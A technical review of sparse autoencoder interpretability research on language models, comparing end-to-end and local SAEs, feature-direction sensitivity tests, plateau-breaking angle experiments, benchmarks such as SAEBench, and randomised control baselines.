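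The end-to-end SAEs come closer than the local ones to making harmless errors, as would be expected of SAEs that discard only what the model doesn't use. But an SAE can also make a large, harmless error by shortening the activation, since layer normalisation undoes much of the change. Braun and colleagues report that at layer 6, excluding first tokens, e2e reconstructions averaged only 0.31 of the original length and e2e+ds reconstructions 0.56, compared with 0.92 for the local SAE.

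This may also explain the sharp rise. If an error mostly shortens the activation, extending it further takes the vector close to zero and then out the other side, pointing backwards. As a rough illustration, take an activation of length 57.7, as in the earlier example, and assume that the e2e reconstruction has a cosine of 0.8 with it. The local error is again at right angles to its reconstruction. The activation then turns by these angles:

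| Perturbation length | Along the local error | Along the e2e error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20° | 7° |
| 40 | 41° | 27° |
| 60 | 58° | 92° |
| 80 | 70° | 136° |

The e2e error rotates the activation less at first and then much more, and this change happens roughly where the study's curves start to climb. The length and the cosine are assumptions, and the model may respond to more than the angle. Still, shrinkage alone could produce much of the curves' shape, even if the SAE has not found a better set of features.

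The study's account of how L0 affects these curves contradicts itself. Both the paper and the forum post state that, for end-to-end SAEs, L0 has opposite effects at short and long lengths, but the effects they describe go in the same direction. Below a length of 50, lower L0 gives a greater KL divergence, except for the e2e SAEs with an L0 of 21.0 or 27.5. Above 70, lower L0 again gives a stronger effect. Either there was no reversal or one of the two descriptions is the wrong way round.

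It is not obvious which description is wrong. If sparser SAEs shorten activations more, their curves should start lower and finish higher, and the mistake would be in the description of short lengths. But sparser e2e SAEs also preserve the predictions less well, which supports that description as written. Daniel Lee suspected that the KL training caused the reversal, because it disappeared for e2e SAEs when he measured distance at the last layer. His reasoning depends on a reversal that the written results do not describe.

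### Why end-to-end features might be weaker

Lee and Heimersheim suggest that e2e features have less effect because they are more isotropic, or spread more evenly over all directions. They cite Braun and colleagues, who measured the cosine similarity between each SAE feature and the most similar other feature in the same dictionary. The average was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the e2e SAE, but only 0.04 higher than in the e2e+ds SAE. The three SAEs had similar performance, so their L0 values differed, at 69.4 for the local SAE, 27.5 for the e2e SAE and 36.8 for the e2e+ds SAE.

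The order fits, since the e2e features were the most spread out and had the least effect. But the distance between neighbours is only a loose guide to isotropy. A dictionary made of nearly parallel pairs would have very similar neighbours, yet it would be isotropic if the pairs pointed in every direction. Another dictionary could have well-separated features and still not be isotropic, because they all lie in 500 of the 768 dimensions. A more direct measure would be how much of each feature's length lies in the high-variance directions. Since e2e features still had more effect than isotropic noise, they cannot be completely isotropic.

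In the forum post, Daniel Lee added that e2e SAEs may keep the KL divergence low by "exploiting the space outside the typical activation space". Their reconstructions are atypical in length, at a third of the normal value. Braun and colleagues also found that two e2e SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different features, whereas local SAEs and e2e+ds SAEs learned similar features across seeds. Many different e2e dictionaries can apparently produce the right predictions, so a given e2e feature may depend more on the training run than on the model.

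The case is weaker for e2e+ds, because its features were stable across seeds and its errors at later layers were close to those of a local SAE. Lee and Heimersheim left open how far their explanation applies to e2e+ds.

### What averages and a single layer leave out

Lee and Heimersheim stress one limitation, their reliance on the mean. The feature test averages over features as well as tokens. Suppose that 10 features in a dictionary of 100 each produce a KL divergence of 2 and the other 90 each produce 0.05. The average is 0.245, the same as for a dictionary in which all 100 features produce 0.245. Someone looking for features that strongly affect the model's output would much prefer the first dictionary.

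A feature can also vary between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how comparable a feature's effects are when researchers intervene on it in different contexts. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the angle at which a plateau ends, which keeps some information about shape that a mean KL divergence discards.

The main comparison of SAE types also comes from layer 6 alone. The e2e reconstructions in Braun and colleagues' study kept 0.67 of the original length at layer 2 and only 0.15 at layer 10, so the extended error curves would probably look different at those layers. Daniel Lee proposed looking for a "positive" baseline, a direction that represents a true feature. Without one, the test can compare SAE features with chance but not with the result a true feature would give.

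### Later ways of training on the output

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, took a different route to influential features. They started from the TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. Their gradient SAE ranks feature $i$, with strength $z_i$, by

$$z_i \left(1 + \beta\, \lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x L \rvert \right)$$

where $\nabla_x L$ describes how the model's loss responds to small changes in the activation. With β set to 100,000, a feature of strength 3 and slope 0.00001 scores 6, while a feature of strength 2 and slope 0.00004 scores 10 and takes its place. The SAE still trains on ordinary reconstruction error, so unlike an e2e SAE it has no incentive to shrink the activation.

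Olmo and colleagues added feature directions to GPT-2 small's activations and measured how much this raised the probability of the tokens each direction points towards. The average increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs. The strongest features in each type of SAE were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing. Its features also added less probability to all other tokens. KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, whether or not it is wanted, so a sensitive-directions test could have failed to detect this improvement or even scored it as a decline.

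Olmo and colleagues' results for end-to-end SAEs do not fit easily with Lee and Heimersheim's. At layer 7, they measured how steeply the loss changes along samples of 30 features, grouped by how close each was to its nearest neighbour. The average slope for end-to-end features was at least as large as for TopK features in all three groups: 2.22 against 2.19 for the most isolated features, 2.50 against 2.31 in the middle, and 3.43 against 2.37 for the most crowded (in units of 0.00001). By this measure, end-to-end features are not weak. But the samples are small, and a slope describes only very short steps, which Olmo and colleagues note may be uninformative on an activation plateau. Within the end-to-end SAE, the most isolated features had the smallest slopes, which gives some support to the isotropy explanation.

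Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the performance gain from end-to-end training does not require using it from the start. He trained SAEs on reconstruction error for 475 million tokens and added the KL term only for the last 25 million. At most sparsity levels on Gemma 2 2B, this matched or beat 500 million tokens of full end-to-end training. For an existing SAE, a very small adjustment to its weights gave more than half the benefit of this fine-tuning. A local SAE's extra loss therefore seems to come largely from a simple, correctable error, and is only weak evidence that its features are wrong.

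The fully end-to-end SAEs reached a similar loss but scored notably lower on several tests in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. These included tests of whether changing selected features alters one concept and leaves others alone. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may have learned fundamentally different features. He also says the features could be closer to the model's own computation but harder for people to interpret. Shrinkage is a less likely cause of the low scores because his version, unlike both of Braun and colleagues' versions, penalises reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

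Karvonen did not measure the effect of pushing along individual feature directions. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses separate KL measures for how well the whole reconstruction preserves the output and how much the output changes when the strongest features are set to zero.

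## Later tests of feature directions and the study's place among SAE evaluations

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along one SAE feature at a time. In September 2024, the month of Lee's forum post, Giglemiani and colleagues tested combinations of features. If a real activation is an unstructured collection of SAE features, swapping its features for others should give a vector that affects GPT-2 small the way a real activation does.

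### Moving towards artificial activations

They built the artificial activations from real ones. In the simple version, they used an SAE to find the active features of a real activation (about 21 on average), then replaced each with another feature that is active about as often in text, keeping the original strengths. The structured version also preserved each feature's cosine similarity to the strongest feature. They chose a new strongest feature, then picked each of the others to be as similar to it as the original feature was to the old strongest one.

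The researchers started from 1,000 real activations at the input to layer 1 and moved the last token's activation towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5. They recorded the step at which the activation leaving the final layer changed fastest, so a lower number means a more sensitive direction. In a second version, each step covered 1% of the distance to the target.

| Target | Mean step, fixed length | Mean step, 1% of the distance |
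|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.11 | 51.65 |
| Structured artificial activation | 43.48 | 55.69 |
| Simple artificial activation | 49.61 | 57.07 |
| SAE features picked at random | 51.30 | 55.25 |
| Cov-random activation | 52.49 | 64.89 |

All of these directions subtract the base activation. The 2024 objection, that such directions have an unfair advantage over ones that don't, therefore does not rule out comparing them with each other. But with steps of fixed length, moving toward a nearer target removes more of the base activation per step, and the structured activations were nearer than the simple ones. With steps of 1%, the gap between structured and simple activations shrank from about six steps to 1.4.

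Giglemiani and colleagues write that both versions still beat random SAE features in this setting, but in their figures the random features came slightly closer to the real result than either version did. The sensitivity results they present as evidence that the arrangement of features matters therefore mostly reflect distance.

The gap between real and cov-random targets remained after the change of step. Their average distances from the base were also similar, at about 40. So the July gap, which Heimersheim and Mendel had found at the same layer, probably did not arise because real targets lie closer. It may still be weak evidence about features. A path to a real activation ends at a point where the model responds differently but just as definitely, so the output has to switch somewhere along the way. A mixture direction does not lead to such a point, which could be why real activations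 lost their advantage when Lee and Heimersheim used mixtures.

When the target was the SAE's reconstruction of a real activation, the mean step was 41.49, almost the same as for the real activation, and reconstructions also had plateaus around them. The artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones. An SAE can therefore preserve most of what this test measures, while a new combination of its features loses some of it. These results all come from a single layer of GPT-2 small.

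Giglemiani and colleagues preferred distance at the last layer to KL divergence because they found that KL divergence stays flat and then rises sharply even when the perturbation comes just before the model computes its probabilities, where no later layer can correct it. Some of the plateau in any KL curve, including those in the 2024 study, may therefore come from the measure itself.

### Pure directions and blends

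In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, from June 2026, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether a model reacts more to a direction than to a blend of that direction with another. Each blend is a weighted sum of two chosen directions, unlike the mixture directions of 2024. On the error-correction account, a perturbation split between two features must be larger before either feature crosses its threshold. Heimersheim had tried a small version of this test in July 2024.

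They rotated the activation instead of adding a vector to it. For a base activation $a$ and a direction $d$, a rotation by angle α gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \lVert a \rVert\, \frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. The length stays the same, and the share of the base activation that remains, cos α, depends only on the angle. Subtracting the base activation from $d$ changes only the part that the formula discards. This removes the problem with difference directions.

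The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved by more than a set threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the median response over 30 five-token prompts, and set the threshold for each pair of directions at half of the smaller of their two maximum responses. They then blended the two directions in varying proportions, $\cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$, after making them perpendicular, and fitted the exponent $p$ in

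$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha \cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha \sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

$\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, and $\alpha$ is the blend's. Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at 30 degrees. If $p$ is 2, an equal blend also breaks it at 30 degrees, and neither direction is privileged. If $p$ is 2.4, the blend breaks it at 32 degrees. If the thresholds were completely independent, $p$ would be infinite and the blend would break it at 45 degrees.

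They ran the main comparison on Gemma-2-9B, perturbing layer 2:

| Direction | How they obtained it | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | average difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE feature | decoder directions of the 33 most active features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | optimised to change later activations as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
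| Random-difference | average difference between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| PCA | directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | no preferred direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The candidate features scored only slightly above the controls. A $p$ of 2.42 corresponds to about two extra degrees in the example above, and the MELBO interval overlaps the one for random differences. MELBO also had the lowest mean of the three candidates, although its directions are the only ones optimised for their effect on the model. Sensitivity is evidently a different property from being privileged over blends.

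This difference lets the test avoid the variance confound. In the 2024 test, an SAE direction could do well just by lying where activations vary a lot. Here, the fit divides each direction's contribution by the sine of its plateau-breaking angle, so high sensitivity alone does not raise $p$. Under the quadratic formula $d^\top F d$, two directions that act independently give a $p$ of 2 however sensitive they are. The PCA result supports this, since PCA directions have the highest variance and still scored about 2.

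Random-difference directions are the closest control to the 2024 mixtures. The difference between two unrelated real activations is a real mixture, and each random-difference direction averages 30 of these. Averaging preserves the shape of the covariance but brings the distribution closer to normal, so the result resembles a cov-random mixture at least as much as a real one. Random-difference directions therefore control well for covariance but less well for sparsity, because an average over 60 activations contains many more features than a single difference, which the study did not test.

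The argument has a gap that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not discuss. The quadratic formula gives exactly $p = 2$ only if the two directions have no cross term in $F$. Suppose each direction scores 1 alone and their effects partly cancel, with a cross term of −0.11. An equal blend then scores lower than either direction alone, and the fitted $p$ is about 2.4 even without any thresholds. A cross term of +0.11 gives about 1.7, so cross terms of random sign would largely average out over many pairs. The fits used only positive amounts of both directions, and repeating them with one direction reversed would be a useful check.

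Other results fit the feature interpretation. Rotating contrastive directions gradually towards random ones lowered $p$ steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a toy network with known features, the true directions scored between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them between 2.3 and 2.6. By that standard, 2.28 is roughly what imperfect SAE features would give, though the toy network has only two layers and its exact values may not carry over.

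The contrastive result held in six models from different families, whereas the SAE result comes from one SAE on one model and covers only the features that were most active in a sample of text. Lee and Heimersheim drew their features at random from those inactive in the current sequence, so the two studies may have tested quite different parts of a dictionary. The 2026 result is evidence that some common SAE features are privileged, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of rarer ones.

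In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for directions with a high $p$, but found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively concluded that every true feature should have a $p$ above 2, but that other directions can have one too.

They first tried a single threshold for all directions but abandoned it because, measured by KL divergence, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. If SAE features vary anywhere near that much, a few of them could dominate the 2024 averages of KL divergence.

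### How models treat artificial activations

Both the July experiments and the 2024 baseline used cov-random activations as stand-ins for real ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues showed that newer models process the two differently. They passed real and artificial vectors through single layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and compared each vector's length before and after. Real activations usually grew moderately. Artificial ones with the same mean and covariance grew less, and at many layers they shrank.

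A simple cutoff on this growth was enough to tell real activations from artificial ones. At the best layer of each model, a real activation grew more than an artificial one in 96.5% to 99.7% of random pairings, compared with 50% expected by chance. At the last layers they tested in Llama and Qwen, this fell to 55.5% and 47.8%. As the artificial vectors passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

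They also followed circular paths through pairs of activations. The output typically went through a stretch of rapid change between two real activations, but usually not between two artificial ones. This fits the explanation above for the July result, that moving towards a real activation means crossing into another region that the model treats as distinct. It is only a partial test, because the July control paths ran from a real activation to an artificial one rather than between two artificial ones.

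A cov-random activation is therefore a poor substitute for a real activation as a starting point or a target. This matters less for the mixture baseline, which uses artificial activations only to choose a direction. Finlayson and colleagues tested points, not directions of this kind. Lee and Heimersheim had already warned that cov-random directions might not be ideal, since real activations are probably more clustered than samples from a normal distribution.

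### What other SAE evaluations measure

Most evaluations of SAEs do not push along single directions at all. The oldest kind measures reconstruction, either as squared error or as the share of the model's performance that survives when the SAE's output replaces the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define this share, called loss recovered, as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

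where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose these are 3.2, 3.6 and 11.2. The SAE has then recovered 95% of the loss, which sounds excellent, although an increase of 0.4 is large for a language model. The score looks generous because deleting an activation entirely does so much damage. It includes no comparison with an arbitrary error of the same size, which is the comparison that Gurnee introduced and the mixtures corrected.

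Automated interpretability scores measure whether a feature's activity is easy to describe. One language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a description, and a second model uses that description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. A high score does not show whether later layers use the feature.

Task benchmarks address that question more directly. SAEBench combines eight metrics, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs. One metric, RAVEL, tests, for example, whether editing SAE features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Unlike a sensitive-directions test, RAVEL distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones, but it works only for concepts that researchers have already labelled. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on such tasks.

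In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations and advised against using two of them. Both measure what happens to simple classifiers after researchers delete selected features, and in some settings SAEs scored worse on both the longer they trained. When Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction. This weakens any ranking of SAEs that relies on small differences in the other scores.

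Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the similar term "feature sensitivity" for a different property, the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. They had a language model write such texts, then checked whether the feature fired. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. This tests the SAE's encoder, which determines when a feature is active. A sensitive-directions test examines how the model responds to the feature's decoder direction, so a feature can pass either test and fail the other.

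### Controls against chance

The 2024 baseline belongs with a smaller group of studies that estimate what score an SAE would get by chance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the two kinds of SAE had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores.

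A random network has learned nothing, so those scores cannot by themselves show that an SAE has found learned computation. They probably reflect structure in the input text that even a random network passes on. SAE features from the random network tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Loss recovered avoids this weakness only because it is meaningless for a random model, whose predictions are terrible with or without the SAE. Heap and colleagues recommend making randomised controls routine.

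Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one control, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the best single feature identified labelled concepts with 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for a fully trained SAE. The gap was much larger on RAVEL, which tests using features to change the model's behaviour, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.72. Learned directions seem to matter more for changing the model's behaviour than for detecting concepts.

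A looser control, in which directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, matched the trained SAE on RAVEL. This is weaker evidence against the SAE than it may seem, because a direction can satisfy the constraint and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to its starting point, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. But tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68, so the control still raises doubts about the SAE.

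Korznikov and colleagues drew the fixed random directions in the 69% result from a normal distribution with mean zero and the covariance of real activations. Rescaled to length one, these directions have the same distribution as cov-random mixtures. Their paper does not cite the 2024 study, and it uses the directions as a dictionary instead of pushing activations along them. This dictionary explained 57% of the variance in activations, compared with 43% for an isotropic one, so matching the covariance makes the baseline harder to beat here too.

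None of SAEBench's eight metrics uses a mixture baseline. Its charts do include a baseline made from principal components, which reconstructs activations perfectly but is not sparse.

Research on steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, faces the same choice of controls. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with isotropic noise, with random directions inside the eight dimensions of greatest variance, and with a version of the steering direction made by randomly flipping the sign of each paired difference before averaging. The last control keeps most of the procedure used to make the steering direction, but it may still point partly along that direction.
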